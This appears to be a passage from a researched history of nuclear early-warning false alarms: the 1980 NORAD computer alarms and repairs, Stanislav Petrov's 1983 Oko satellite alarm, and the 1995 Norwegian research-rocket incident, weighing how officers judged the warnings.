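The reported attack did not follow a logical sequence. In a real attack, the satellites would report ICBMs about 12 minutes before BMEWS could detect them. The 2,020 ICBMs appeared at SAC six minutes into the alarm, so the satellites should have reported them before the alarm began. The SLBMs had meanwhile vanished from SAC's display, and they later reappeared at the Pentagon. The 220 ICBMs that had supposedly landed should have left much more obvious evidence.

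The disagreement between the posts was also a matter of corroboration, because officers were comparing one display with another. Attack size mattered only because the numbers conflicted and kept changing. Hart and Goldwater do not include among their reasons that two missiles were too few or that 2,020 were too many.

These reasons were not equally strong. NORAD's data should have been the same at every post, so differing numbers showed that equipment had failed, as did a display that changed at random. But equipment can also fail during a real attack, so neither fault ruled one out. The only direct evidence against an attack was that working sensors had detected no sign of one.

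The earliest account also emphasizes the sensors most. Four days after the first June alarm, the Department of Defense told Carter that sensor readings appeared on the same boards as the computer's counts. Because these readings showed nothing, the duty officers knew "from the beginning" that the alarm was probably false. The other two reasons come from Senate staff's later interviews with the officers, who by then had had time to organize their thoughts.

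Hart and Goldwater worried that officers might mistake a real attack for a false alarm. They noticed "an air of confusion" after the officers had decided that the data were wrong, and they asked whether the posts could have handled a real attack that began with stray data in the system. An enemy who knew that officers dismissed inconsistent warnings might try to produce such warnings. Direct feeds from the sensors also help protect against this, if officers keep watching them after deciding that a display is faulty.

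Bowsher (1985), the head of GAO, told Congress in *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* that NORAD's computers and those at the other three posts processed data differently and could reach different assessments from the same input. The Air Force had recognised the problem in 1980, but about half of the differences remained when he testified five years later. While they remained, two posts could disagree about a real attack even if all their equipment was working.

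### Bomber engines and a conference that nobody needed

On 3 June, two minutes after the first warning, a klaxon sent SAC crews to their aircraft, according to the NORAD talking paper *3/6 June False Indications* (Budura, 1980). The crews started their engines and awaited orders. Brown later wrote that the right people had recognised the warning as false within two to three minutes, so the klaxon sounded at about the same time as that judgement or slightly before it.

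According to Hart and Goldwater, SAC had already telephoned NORAD, whose staff said they had no sign of any SLBM launch. The duty officer still alerted the bomber crews, because the instructions were to do so on any indication of attack. Borning counts about 100 B-52 crews that received the order. When the display cleared, SAC told the crews to shut down their engines but stay in their aircraft.

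Brown defended the practice because SAC no longer kept some of its nuclear-armed bombers in the air at all times, as it had in the 1950s and 1960s. With the bombers on the ground, crews had to move at the first warning, however unlikely it looked. Hart and Goldwater also considered the order prudent, since starting a bomber's engines did not send it to its target. But observers, especially in the Soviet Union, might read more into these preparations than SAC intended.

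The rest of the alarm took much longer than the judgement. According to Budura's times, the NMCC called a missile display conference 14 minutes after the first warning and raised it to a threat assessment conference ten minutes later, by which time every post believed the data were false. Hart and Goldwater explain that the NMCC's duty officer used the higher conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat.

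Calling a threat assessment conference was an odd way to end an alarm, because the conference itself triggered precautions. The Pacific Command launched its airborne command post from Hawaii only because the conference had begun. Hart and Goldwater say that the aircraft took off after NORAD had confirmed that there was no threat, while Budura lists the launch a few minutes before NORAD's formal assessment. Both accounts could be right if Budura recorded the time of the order rather than the take-off. The aircraft stayed up for several hours.

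The conference ended 32 minutes after the first false display, and SAC stood its crews down a minute later, so the whole alarm lasted slightly longer than the flight of an ICBM from the Soviet Union. Borning says the alert lasted three minutes and 12 seconds, but he worked from public sources, and the times in the secret papers are more reliable.

Hart and Goldwater asked whether anyone could write a checklist for every situation, and whether training gave officers the right balance between checklists and their own judgement. On 3 June the officers judged the warning correctly and quickly, but their procedures gave them no equally quick way to act on that judgement.

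### The safeguard that failed on 6 June

NORAD had received false missile counts on 28 May, but they lasted only about six seconds, so nobody took any alert action. NORAD began a technical investigation, but the multiplexer stayed in service and failed again six days later.

After the alarm of 3 June, programmers installed what Budura calls a "software trap", meant to recognise the error if it recurred and stop the false data from going out. Engineers also returned the computers to their 3 June arrangement, hoping to reproduce the fault and find its source. They reproduced the fault on the afternoon of 6 June, but the trap did not catch the error in time, and SAC's display showed 2,000 ICBMs.

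Brown's memorandum does not explain why the trap failed. One difficulty was that programmers had to design it before anyone understood the fault, when they knew only a few of the false messages the fault could produce.

SAC again sent crews to their aircraft and had them start the engines, even though everyone involved knew that NORAD's equipment had produced false warnings three days earlier. But the command posts had kept a secure telephone line open since the first alarm, so that officers could overrule a false display at once. According to Budura, NORAD formally reported no confidence in the warning after three and a half minutes, compared with nearly half an hour on 3 June. The president's airborne command post did not move, according to the White House memorandum written that day.

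The open line probably helped, as did the recent experience of the same fault. The missile display conference ended after four minutes. GAO also lists a threat assessment conference for that day, apparently by mistake. False numbers kept appearing for another ten minutes, and SAC stayed on alert until they had stopped, 17 minutes after the first one.

The search for the fault partly repeated the mistake of November 1979, because engineers were again experimenting on equipment that could send warnings to the command posts. The separate test facility was not yet ready, and a fault in the live system's hardware was hard to study elsewhere anyway. The engineers could still have disconnected the lines to SAC or told its duty officer to ignore any warnings they carried, but either step would have been risky if a real attack had come.

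### The repairs

NORAD first stopped using the multiplexer and switched to a backup computer with completely different hardware and software, which sent the same information to all the command posts. Brown told Carter that with this change NORAD lost some of the displays that helped it assess an attack in detail. For a time, its officers had more reliable warnings but less help in judging an attack's size and pattern.

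Engineers then added two kinds of error-checking code to the messages. A parity check adds a binary digit to a group of digits so that the total number of ones is always even, for example. If a chip changes 0000 to 0010, the number of ones becomes odd and the receiver can detect the error. A cyclic redundancy check treats the message as one long binary number, divides it by a fixed number and sends the remainder with the message. The receiver repeats the division, and a different remainder shows that the message changed on the way.

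These codes can detect damage to a message in transmission, but not content that was already false when it was sent. The simulated attack of November 1979 could therefore have passed both checks.

NORAD also removed the spaces for missile counts from the messages that tested the lines, so these messages reported only the state of the communications system. If the equipment did send a message with a missile count, an alarm would sound in NORAD's command post. A new display there showed everything sent to the other posts, and GAO reported that NORAD's commander now had to release every warning message. If these changes had been in place on 3 June, NORAD could have told SAC that NORAD's equipment was sending the false count, instead of only saying that it had detected no launch.

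The change that most directly affected nuclear forces was an instruction to SAC. Under most conditions, the duty officer now had to compare NORAD's data with direct sensor data before alerting the crews. Budura gives a stricter version, in which SAC would wait until NORAD reported medium or high confidence or until direct sensor data arrived. The check would cost the bombers some time in a real attack, but a single faulty computer could no longer cause crews to start their engines.

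The engineers and commanders dealt with the false counts by protecting the messages and checking the sensors. None of the repairs involved officers judging whether the number of missiles made sense.

### "Human safeguards" and Sagan's critique

Brown argued in his memorandum of 13 June that the alarms had shown the value of "human safeguards". He wrote that the warning system had to be partly automated because missiles' flight times were short, and that the automated parts would sometimes produce misleading data. He said that people would catch every false alert, whatever its cause, and that there was "no chance" of any irretrievable action based on ambiguous computer information. Hart and Goldwater largely agreed. They wrote that the system as a whole had worked properly because people had corrected the machine's error, and they denied that the United States had come close to nuclear war.

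Other officials were more concerned. The GAO wrote in 1981 that the false warnings had "nearly caused an international crisis", and Bowsher told Congress in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Neither explained what more the forces might have done. Borning criticized the military's reliance on computers but agreed with most reviewers that the United States had not come close to launching its missiles.

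In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan objects that a good outcome does not prove a system is safe. According to the National Security Archive's summary, he argues that the false warnings were symptoms of deeper problems in the design of the command system. Defense officials learned too little because they preferred to blame a cheap chip or a person with the wrong tape. Sagan treats the events as "normal accidents", failures that are bound to occur in systems whose many parts affect one another in complicated ways. Fixing one part does not prevent the next accident, which will start somewhere else.

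The record from November 1979 to June 1980 supports much of this. Brown had assured Carter that test data would not cause another false alarm, but test data entered the live system again in March. NORAD did not remove the faulty machine after the brief error of 28 May. The trap installed after 3 June failed on 6 June. Bowsher reported in 1985 that false events "have not stopped", although NORAD had dealt with the causes of the earlier ones.

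The investigators also found organisational weaknesses but were reluctant to connect them with the alarms. Hart and Goldwater criticised the division of the warning system among four Air Force commands, yet found no evidence that it had contributed to the June alarms. They also blamed the obsolete computers on slow purchasing rules. GAO instead blamed scattered management and an order to use standard military computers that were unsuited to processing warnings as they arrived. It attributed the false alarms themselves to faulty procedures and too few checks on outgoing messages. Those are failures of design and management, so GAO's finding is closer to Sagan's view than to the explanation that a cheap chip was at fault.

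Engineers have reached similar conclusions about other disasters. The Nautilus Institute's *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* cites the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, the Deepwater Horizon oil spill and the Fukushima nuclear accident, in which poor controls and decisions mattered at least as much as technical faults.

Sagan's charge that officials learned too little needs some qualification. NORAD launched ten fighters in November 1979 and none in June 1980. SAC changed the rule under which its bomber crews had twice started their engines. Bruce Blair, another critic of the command system, wrote that warning failures continued after 1980 but did not trigger alert measures, which suggests that the new rule worked. Brown also privately told Carter on 7 June that the situation was "very serious" and had further weakened his confidence in the computers. In July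 he warned that an unrelated malfunction might cause another false alert. He also feared that repeated false alarms might lead officers to ignore a real one.

The June alarms could not show how well people would judge a false warning in worse circumstances, such as when it coincided with a Soviet missile test, a possibility that worried Sagan. This was unlikely to happen during any one alarm. If 50 to 60 launches were spread evenly over a year, the chance that one would fall within a particular 33-minute alarm was about 1 in 300, and most launches pointed in harmless directions. But the chance would grow with the number of alarms.

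A political crisis, Sagan's other example, is the more serious possibility. Borning argued that officers would be slower to blame a computer in a crisis, and that each side might respond to the other's precautions with its own. Pentagon officials saw no rise in Soviet readiness after 3 June, but they would not rule out another false alarm starting such a chain reaction. When the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, asked about the alerts on 16 June, Secretary of State Edmund Muskie replied that human judgement kept false signals from creating a danger of war. Much therefore depended on how Soviet officers judged their own warnings. An American defense official quoted by the National Security Archive said, "I hope they have as secure a system as we do".

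## September 1983: five missiles reported by a Soviet satellite system

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, an alarm sounded at Serpukhov-15, the bunker near Moscow that received data from the Soviet Oko satellites. Its computers reported that the United States had launched an ICBM, and then four more. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the alarm was false. He later explained that nobody would start a war with only five missiles. Of the four alarms between 1979 and 1995, this is the clearest case of an officer doubting a warning because of its size. But Petrov also had other reasons, and his doubts began when the computers had reported only one missile.

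In 1979 and 1980, American officers caught their computers' mistakes by checking satellite data. Petrov could not do the same, because his false warning came from a satellite. Forden singles out the 1983 alarm for this reason in the abstract of a 2001 paper for the Cato Institute, writing that in the other three, satellites reassured leaders that no attack was under way.

### How the Oko satellites looked for launches

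*History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (Podvig, 2002) gives the fullest technical description of the satellites. Each satellite followed a long, narrow orbit that took it from about 600 km above the Earth to about 39,700 km and back, twice a day. It moved slowest at the top of this orbit, so it spent hours high over the Northern Hemisphere.

A satellite could see a missile's exhaust against black space only when the satellite was less than about 12 degrees above the horizon as viewed from the missile. Each satellite was in the right position for about six hours a day, so four could just cover 24 hours. The designers planned for nine so that several could watch the same missile fields at once. They knew that direct sunlight or reflections from clouds could blind a satellite, and thought it unlikely that this would happen to all of them together.

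The main telescope had an infrared sensor and a mirror about 50 cm across. Several smaller telescopes gave the operators an additional, wider view, probably in both infrared and visible light. The satellites transmitted their images in real time to Serpukhov-15, where a computer searched them for bright points that resembled a burning motor, classified these as launches and gave each warning a reliability rating. Podvig explains that much of the assessment had to be automatic because there was so little time to make it.

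The Soviet Union chose the grazing view partly because it lacked sensors that could pick out a missile against the bright surface of the Earth. Its planners also wanted to detect only ICBMs launched from American territory. They left out SLBMs because they did not think those missiles alone could seriously threaten Soviet strategic forces. The system was mainly meant to detect an attack large enough to endanger Soviet retaliation. It did not have to detect isolated launches, but its software could still raise an alarm over a single bright point.

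The satellites were unreliable. Of the first 13, launched between 1972 and 1979, only seven worked for more than 100 days. Each carried an explosive charge that went off if the satellite lost contact with the ground, and 11 of the first 31 destroyed themselves this way. The system went on combat duty in 1982 with seven working satellites. Going by Podvig's list of launches, it also had seven on the night of the alarm, after one satellite missed its orbit in July and another blew itself up in August.

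### Sun, cloud and satellite in line

In *False alarm, nuclear danger*, Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) reconstructed the positions of the sun and the satellite. Cosmos 1382, whose turn it was to watch the United States, was just reaching the top of its orbit. Northern Europe, directly below it, was dark, and the line between night and day ran across the North Pole. When the alarm sounded, a straight line from the satellite through Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, the main American ICBM field, would have led to the sun.

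Clouds usually scatter sunlight in all directions, so only a little reaches any one satellite. But when the sun, a cloud and a satellite are in line, the cloud can act like a mirror and send much more light towards the satellite, as a lake does when the sun is low. Near the autumn equinox, the sun could line up with the missile fields and the satellite. Very high clouds would also have had less air above them to absorb the infrared light. As other clouds began to reflect sunlight, the computer would have counted further launches.

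Soviet designers had chosen the grazing angle so that any light from clouds would weaken as it passed through a lot of air, but that night the angle made the reflection stronger. Forden could not tell whether the designers had failed to foresee this effect. He thought that night's alignment might have been the first of its kind since the system began operating.

The three writers call their explanation a guess. They inferred the high clouds from the geometry, not from a weather record. Podvig attributes the error to software that could not properly handle reflected sunlight. This is compatible with the reconstruction, since the sensor detected real light and the program misclassified it. In principle, a program could distinguish a missile from a reflection by watching for longer, because a missile climbs and its motor burns out within minutes, while a reflection stays with its cloud. Podvig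 does not say whether Oko's software made this comparison.

According to a study by Chatham House, a London research institute, Petrov checked the readings of other Oko satellites and found that they matched the first warning. This is hard to reconcile with a reflection from clouds. A mirror-like reflection depends on the exact position of the viewer, so a satellite elsewhere should not have detected the same five points. Either clouds reflected light towards two satellites at once, or the other readings came from the same faulty processing, or this detail is wrong. Forden and his co-authors mention only one satellite, Cosmos 1382.

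### One missile, then five

Petrov had reasons to distrust the system before the alarm. He was an engineer, and according to Chatham House he had spent several weeks removing errors from the main computer. He also believed the authorities had rushed the satellites into service. He was on duty that night only because a colleague was ill.

The journalist David Hoffman, who interviewed Petrov, describes the alarm in *The Dead Hand* (2009), and Korducki (2025) summarises his account in *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon*. A siren sounded and a panel lit up with "LAUNCH" in red letters. The computer rated the report of a single missile as highly reliable. More reports followed, the panel changed to "MISSILE ATTACK", and Petrov's staff began to panic.

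The size of the reported attack was least plausible when the display showed only one missile. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, writes that some officers already doubted that the United States would send a lone ICBM, which could not have affected the Soviet ability to strike back. *Nuclear false alarm* (Physics Today, 2016) also states that Petrov suspected a false alarm from the first report and still did when the other four arrived. His well-known remark about five missiles must therefore describe how he justified his decision at the end, not how his doubts began.

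The reliability rating also made Petrov suspicious, because the console showed a "3", the highest level, which he thought the system could not technically reach in that night's conditions. An officer who knew less about the equipment might have taken it as strong confirmation. The Center adds that he reset the system and the alarms continued. A reset could have cleared a temporary computer fault, but it could not have removed sunlight from the satellite's view.

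The operators then looked for the missile in the satellite's images but did not find it. Korducki says only that the telescopes provided no confirmation, whereas Chatham House says that poor weather prevented a visual check. The absence of visible exhaust was good evidence against a launch if the operators had a clear view of the field, but no evidence either way if they could not see it.

The four further reports made a momentary glitch less likely, but the reported attack was still tiny. Five missiles were less than 0.5 per cent of the American ICBM force. Even with three warheads each, they would have carried only 15 of the roughly 2,800 warheads needed to attack the Soviet silos.

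The reported missiles all came from one base, which was as odd as their small number. Chatham House lists among Petrov's reasons his assumption that a first strike would not come from only one base. A local cause, such as a patch of cloud, would also be likely to produce false reports from a single base, so the pattern suggested an error.

American planners had options for limited strikes, so an attack with five missiles was possible. But the small attack that Soviet leaders most feared was a decapitation strike, and ICBMs from Montana were badly suited to one because they would have taken about half an hour to arrive. The United States was about to deploy Pershing II missiles in Europe, much closer to Soviet targets, but Oko could not detect launches from there or from submarines. The small number of missiles was therefore stronger evidence of a false alarm in a warning from Oko than it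 would have been in a warning from a radar facing Europe or the sea.

Chatham House argues that Soviet fears of an American first strike gave the warning more credibility than it would have had at other times. KGB officers had been collecting possible signs of such a strike since 1981, and Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader, had earlier headed the KGB. An attack had also become easier to believe after 1 September, when a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner, killing all 269 people on board. Petrov nevertheless had a gut feeling that the United States would not attack suddenly in this way.

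### When the radars could help

Radar could not have detected the missiles when the alarm began, although many accounts list the lack of radar confirmation among Petrov's reasons for judging the alarm false. Forden and colleagues estimate that radar gave Soviet leaders up to 15 minutes' warning before impact, and that the satellites were meant to extend this to about 30. Even in a real attack, radar would therefore have shown nothing for about the first 15 minutes of a missile's flight from Montana.

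According to the interview in the Los Angeles Times' *Russian who 'saved the world' recalls his decision as 50/50* (2015), Petrov took into account that the radars could not confirm a launch and that they detected missiles only well after take-off. He considered the radars more reliable than the satellites. This could have been a reason to wait for radar data, but the initial lack of radar detections was no reason to think the alarm false.

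How long Petrov took is uncertain. *The Dead Hand*, Hunt's review of Hoffman's book, puts it at ten minutes, and Chatham House estimates that there were eight to fifteen minutes for any checks. On either estimate, he had to decide before the radars could show whether the attack was real, or just as they were becoming able to. He based his decision mainly on the small size of the reported attack, its launch from a single base and his knowledge of the equipment. The radars then detected no missiles, which confirmed his decision.

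### Petrov's interviews and Votintsev's memoir

The public first learned of the alarm from General Yury Votintsev, who had commanded the Soviet missile and space defence forces. He held the command from 1967 to 1986 and his memoir dates from 1993, according to *Зона ответственности* ("Zone of Responsibility"; Поздеев, 2019), a book for the centenary of his birth. Petrov's best-known interviews came later. The Washington Post published an account in 1999, and *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound* (Sweeney, 2022) retells how the system reported five missiles, one after another.

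Petrov's emphasis varied between accounts. In a remark that Forden quotes, he sounds sure of his reasoning: "when people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles". Physics Today reports that he called the small number of missiles his main reason. In the 2015 interview, he put the odds that the attack was real at 50/50. That year he also told Time that he and his colleagues had built the system to rule out false alarms, although he had reason to distrust it in 1983.

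These statements need not conflict, because an officer can find five missiles absurd and still be unsure, especially when a computer designed to avoid false alarms gives its highest rating. But if Petrov thought the odds were even, the size check had only offset the satellite evidence, without convincing him that the alarm was false. He then had to choose which mistake he would rather make.

Petrov gave the 1999 account 16 years after the event and the 2015 interviews 32 years after it. By then he had told the story many times, and journalists clearly favoured one of his reasons. We can be much more certain that he judged the alarm false than of how much each reason contributed. Hoffman's book is not an independent check on Petrov's thinking, since Hoffman relied on Petrov for it. Chatham House also says its account comes primarily from Petrov's published interviews.

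Votintsev is a more independent source, because he had no reason to make Petrov a hero. According to the Los Angeles Times, he did not support Petrov at the time. His memoir, which Podvig cites, supports the view that the Oko system was unreliable, with malfunctions and software problems, and that operators could use images as a separate check for a launch. But Votintsev could not know what Petrov was thinking when the siren sounded.

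### What reached Petrov's superiors

Hoffman describes the chain of command in a passage of *The Dead Hand* that Chatham House quotes. Petrov supervised the staff who monitored the satellite signals. He reported to the headquarters of the warning system, which reported to the General Staff. The General Staff would then have consulted Andropov about retaliation.

Writers disagree about what Petrov told his superiors. Forden says he refused to pass on the alert. Korducki, following Hoffman, writes that he called his commanders and told them the alert was false. Chatham House also says he reported a false alarm, and adds that the rules required him to inform his supervisors.

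Forden and his co-authors thought the warnings might have gone to the General Staff automatically, because Petrov's later account suggests that its officers were telephoning him for more information and so probably already knew of the alarm. In 2025 Podvig told Korducki that any launch alert went automatically through the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff to the national leadership. His 2002 article is less clear, because he writes there that the system "almost generated" a serious false alarm.

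Most likely, the computers sent up the warning while Petrov separately reported that he did not believe it. Forden's version is compatible with this if Petrov refused to confirm the warning rather than to transmit it. In that case, his superiors still received the alarm, and he influenced what they thought of it in the minutes before the radars could provide evidence. According to Chatham House, it is generally understood that the details did not reach the most senior officials at the time, but accounts differ on this too.

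### Whether Petrov prevented a nuclear war

Petrov had no authority to launch missiles, and he could not have forbidden anyone else to do so. Popular accounts often give him more power than he had. Hunt, for example, writes that Petrov had to decide whether to launch a counterattack. A mistaken report from him could have caused a war only if officers at several higher levels had accepted it and the leadership had ordered a launch before the radars contradicted the satellites.

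Podvig thinks there would have been no launch even then. "Nobody would've pressed the button," he told Korducki. By his account, the leadership would first have issued a preliminary command, which only made it possible to transmit a launch order. The order itself would have followed only after direct evidence of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, which a false alarm could not have provided.

Chatham House also believes that the Soviet Union planned to launch "under attack" rather than on warning. In American plans of the late 1970s, "launch under attack" meant firing before the enemy's warheads landed, but in Podvig's account of Soviet practice, some warheads would already have exploded before the Soviet Union fired. Under the Soviet rule, leaders risked losing many of their missiles, but a sensor error alone could not lead them to start a war.

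Podvig has grown more certain over time. In 2000 he and his co-authors wrote that it was unclear how a launch would have been authorised in 1983. His research on the warning system gives his later view some support. The satellites could not detect submarine-launched missiles, the radar network was incomplete, and the Soviet Union never had a system that could detect every possible attack. A government that depended on launching before impact would have needed better coverage. But Soviet planners had at least wanted the option of launching on warning, since they had it in mind when they drew up a combined system of satellites and radars in 1972.

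Forden sees a greater risk of disaster than Podvig does. He suggests that Soviet commanders may have held back because they did not want to start a war on data from a new and unique system. He therefore thinks their caution may have depended partly on the circumstances, while Podvig thinks the procedure itself would have prevented a launch. Podvig has the better evidence because he explains the steps between a warning and a launch, but leaders can depart from a procedure, especially if they believe they are about to die.

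If Petrov had confirmed the attack, the more realistic danger was the preliminary command. Chatham House explains that it would have unlocked the chain of command and readied it for a launch order. American intelligence might have noticed the preparations, and the United States might have responded with its own. Borning worried about this kind of chain reaction after the alarms of 1980. Nobody can say how likely it was. Podvig notes that false alarms were fairly common and that officers had procedures for checking them, so others would probably have caught the mistake.

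The claim that Petrov alone prevented a nuclear war is therefore very probably wrong. He still made the right judgement, and it took some courage. Podvig points out that the Soviet military was proud of its computerised warning system. Petrov contradicted it without knowing what his superiors would do. Another officer might have confirmed the warning. Bruce Blair, who knew Petrov, thought he was unusual because nobody had conditioned him to tick boxes and accept a computer's assessment as final.

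### If the satellites had reported hundreds of missiles

Forden thinks the Soviet Union might have launched its missiles by mistake if reflected sunlight had produced hundreds of apparent launches instead of five. Podvig's account of the procedure gives strong reason to doubt this. But even if Podvig is right, Forden's example exposes a weakness in Petrov's reasoning.

Petrov expected a real attack to be massive, so the report of a small one looked false to him. The same reasoning would have made a false report of a massive attack look real. The number of apparent launches depended on how many clouds reflected light towards the satellite, not on American intentions, so he was fortunate that the system reported an implausibly small attack.

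Sunlight was perhaps unlikely to cause hundreds of false reports at once. The satellite had all the American ICBM bases in view, but a cloud acts as a mirror only when it is almost exactly in line with the satellite and the sun. Clouds over bases hundreds of miles apart would seldom line up this way at the same time. Other faults were not limited in this way. The failed American chip of 1980 produced a count of 200 as easily as 2, and the simulation of November 1979 was designed to be realistic.

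Some of Petrov's other reasons would still have applied, because the system was new and prone to errors and he knew about its faults. But the reports would probably have come from many bases instead of one, and the highest reliability rating might have seemed natural for such a large attack.

A larger false attack would have made corroboration more useful. Operators might miss the exhaust of one missile in a poor image, but would be much less likely to miss hundreds. After about 15 minutes, empty radar screens would have been overwhelming evidence against an attack by hundreds of missiles, whereas a faulty or badly placed radar might conceivably have missed one. In November 1979 the American officers had this kind of evidence within minutes. Petrov would have had to wait for the radars, while his superiors would have been looking at a report of the kind of attack that Oko was built to detect.

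### The investigation

After the alarm, investigators examined Petrov's conduct. Forden and colleagues report that he believed they tried to make him a scapegoat, blaming human error to avoid admitting that the equipment was flawed and had gone into service too early. This is only his account, but it fits what he said about why he received no reward. In a 2004 interview quoted by Chatham House, he explained that if the authorities had decorated him, someone else would have had to take the blame, above all the system's developers, including eminent scientists who had received enormous sums.

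In February 1984, less than five months after the alarm, the Soviet government made Votintsev a Hero of Socialist Labour for his services to the country's defence, according to Поздеев. He had commanded the missile and space defence forces for more than 16 years, so the award does not prove that anyone covered up the failure. Petrov, who had recognised the system's error, received nothing, and secrecy kept the public from asking why. He told the Los Angeles Times that without Votintsev's disclosure he "would have forgotten about it like a bad dream".

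After the American alarms, Senate staff and congressional auditors questioned the military and published much of what they learned. The Soviet investigators worked in secret, so people outside the armed forces had to reconstruct the cause years later from satellite orbits, a general's memoir and Petrov's memory. They therefore know more about the sun's position during the alarm than about how the software failed.

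### Changes to the satellites and software

In March 1984, six months after the alarm, the Soviet Union launched the Oko satellite Cosmos-1546 into geostationary orbit. A satellite in this orbit circles the Earth once a day above the equator, so it stays over the same place. By May, Cosmos-1546 was in position over the Atlantic, where it could watch the American missile fields continuously.

The new satellite was of the same type as the others and also looked across the Earth's edge, so reflections could affect it too. But it viewed the fields from a different direction, and Forden and his co-authors argue that at least one satellite would therefore always have a view free of reflections. If only one satellite reported launches, operators would have reason to suspect the sun. This was a weaker safeguard than dual phenomenology, because both satellites used infrared sensors and sent their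 data to the same control station, where a software error could still have produced a false warning from both.

The alarm probably does not fully explain the geostationary satellites, which Forden describes as apparently a response to it. Podvig reports that the Soviet Union had registered seven geostationary positions with the International Telecommunication Union in 1981 and had planned to start using the first in 1982. Six months would also have been very little time to prepare a new kind of deployment from scratch. The alarm may have made the already planned launch more urgent.

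Engineers also changed the hardware and software to filter out such reflections, according to Forden and his co-authors, who do not describe the filters. Over the next 15 years, operators collected data on natural events that could resemble a launch, which made the software rely less on its designers' guesses about what the satellites would see.

Other changes made the satellites last longer. In 1983 engineers removed the explosive charges, and improvements in the mid-1980s raised a satellite's average working life from about 20 months to about 40, so more satellites could watch the missile fields at the same time. In December 1987 the system reached its planned strength of nine satellites in elongated orbits, with a tenth in geostationary orbit.

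In 1979 the Soviet leadership ordered the development of a second generation of satellites, which were meant to look down at the Earth, as the American ones did, and to detect submarine-launched missiles as well. Oko's problems delayed the work, and the first one did not fly until February 1991. The older satellites remained the core of the system, with eight or nine of them in elongated orbits until 1996.

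## January 1995: a single rocket launched from Norway

On the morning of 25 January 1995, a Russian radar detected a large rocket climbing from the coast of northern Norway. The rocket carried instruments to study the northern lights, but on radar it resembled a missile from an American submarine. No equipment had failed, and *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* cites the launch as a case of accurate but ambiguous sensor data. The size of the apparent attack was less help to the Russian officers than it had been to Petrov, whose warning of five ICBMs from Montana made little military sense. One feared attack might begin with a single missile from the Norwegian Sea.

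### The rocket and the letter

NASA and Norwegian scientists launched the rocket, a Black Brant XII, from the Andøya range at about 06:24 GMT. Its four stages burned and dropped away in turn. The fourth burned out 93 seconds after launch, according to RealClearHistory's *An Almost Nuclear War By Accident* (2018), and the payload coasted almost straight up. It reached 1,453 km, according to the US European Command. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, reports that the payload came down in the Arctic Ocean more than 1,000 km from Russia.

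Norway's Foreign Ministry had given notice of the launch in a letter to the embassies in Oslo on 21 December 1994. Scientists planned to launch three rockets, one of them a four-stage Black Brant XII, between 15 January and 10 February. Depending on scientific conditions, they could launch on any day in that period between five in the morning and noon. The letter listed, for ships, the areas where the stages would land. The fourth stage's area was centred less than 500 km from the North Pole.

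The ministry asked for no reply, so it could not know whether the information had reached the radar crews. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, thinks the radar operators, and perhaps the early-warning command centre, most likely never received it. He adds that the Black Brant XII was much larger than any rocket previously launched from Andøya. The range had already launched more than 600 rockets, so an official in Moscow could also have read the letter and filed it as routine.

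Even if the letter had reached the radar crews, it would have helped them only partly. It gave no exact launch time and no altitude or speed for the rocket. Its most useful detail was the landing area of the fourth stage, which an officer could have compared with the track on the screen.

### How a research rocket resembled a Trident

The radar that detected the rocket stood near Olenegorsk, on the Kola Peninsula. Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn’t Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020), a collection of Western and Russian accounts, includes a Russian army newspaper article that also gives the radar station at Pechora a role. A second radar could confirm that a rocket was there, but not what kind it was.

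Forden and colleagues compared the flight with that of a Trident, the main American SLBM. The Black Brant's first two stages fell away before the rocket rose above the radar's horizon. The third stage also burned out below the horizon, but its momentum carried it into view. It then trailed the rocket at about the same speed and distance as a Trident's discarded first stage would trail the missile. The fourth stage had roughly the height and speed of a Trident during its second-stage burn. The Black Brant also ejected its nosecone at a height and speed similar to a Trident's.

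The Russian radars had limited resolution and could measure little more than the object's height and speed. Forden and his co-authors think it nearly certain that the radar computers were programmed to raise an alarm when they detected this combination of signs. They inferred this from the two flight paths, because Russia has never released official details. Nikolai Sokov, a former Soviet and Russian diplomat, also wrote that the computers had classified the rocket as a combat missile.

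The apparent launch point was also consistent with a submarine launch. According to *Nuclear War and the Science Experiment of January 25, 1995* (Wright, 2015), the radar data indicated a launch from the Norwegian Sea. When a radar first detects a rocket high above the ground, the launch point has to be estimated from the rocket's path, and a small error could make a launch from a coastal island look like one from a submarine offshore.

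### The radar-blinding scenario

The rocket resembled a Trident, but it was alone and heading away from Russia. Forden and his co-authors attribute the concern it caused to its path, which crossed the route that ICBMs would take from the main Minuteman fields to Moscow. A Trident on that path could have carried several warheads meant to explode high above the Arctic and blind the Russian radars.

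FAS's *Strategic Command and Control* suggests that the Russian general on duty may have feared an electromagnetic pulse from even a lone missile. A nuclear explosion at great height produces such a pulse, a burst of radio energy that can damage electronics far away. The explosion also strips electrons from atoms in the air, and the charged air can absorb or bend radar signals for some minutes. If its radars were blinded, Russia could not have counted the warheads behind the first missile. A missile could have these effects without landing in Russia, so the rocket's northward course did not rule out the danger.

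In *How a nuclear near-miss in ’95 would be a disaster today*, Postol (2015) writes that the rocket's flight "exactly fit the template" of an attack in which explosions hide a much larger number of Trident warheads from Russian radar. Submarines in the North Atlantic would have launched these warheads earlier, and they would still be below the radar horizon at the time of the explosions. The warheads would then destroy Russia's land-based missiles before Russia could launch them.

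A second interpretation was a decapitation strike on Moscow. Forden and his co-authors calculated that a Trident missile launched from the Atlantic could destroy the city less than ten minutes after a radar first detected the missile. The officers may not have been able to rule out a landing on Russian territory until the radar had tracked the rocket for a while.

A plausibility check based on size alone would have been of little use. A single missile would have fit a strike meant to blind Russian radar, and could have been enough for an attack on the leadership. It also fit a research launch, by far the most common reason for a rocket to rise from that coast, but the radar crews apparently did not know that a research rocket could look like this one.

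### What counted against an attack

The first thing that helped the Russians dismiss the rocket was its track. American officers had dismissed a Soviet missile in March 1980 once they knew where it would land, and the Russians could do the same. In a 1997 article excerpted by Russia Matters, the newspaper Izvestia quoted an officer who explained that the rocket was heading towards Spitsbergen and so "required no extraordinary actions".

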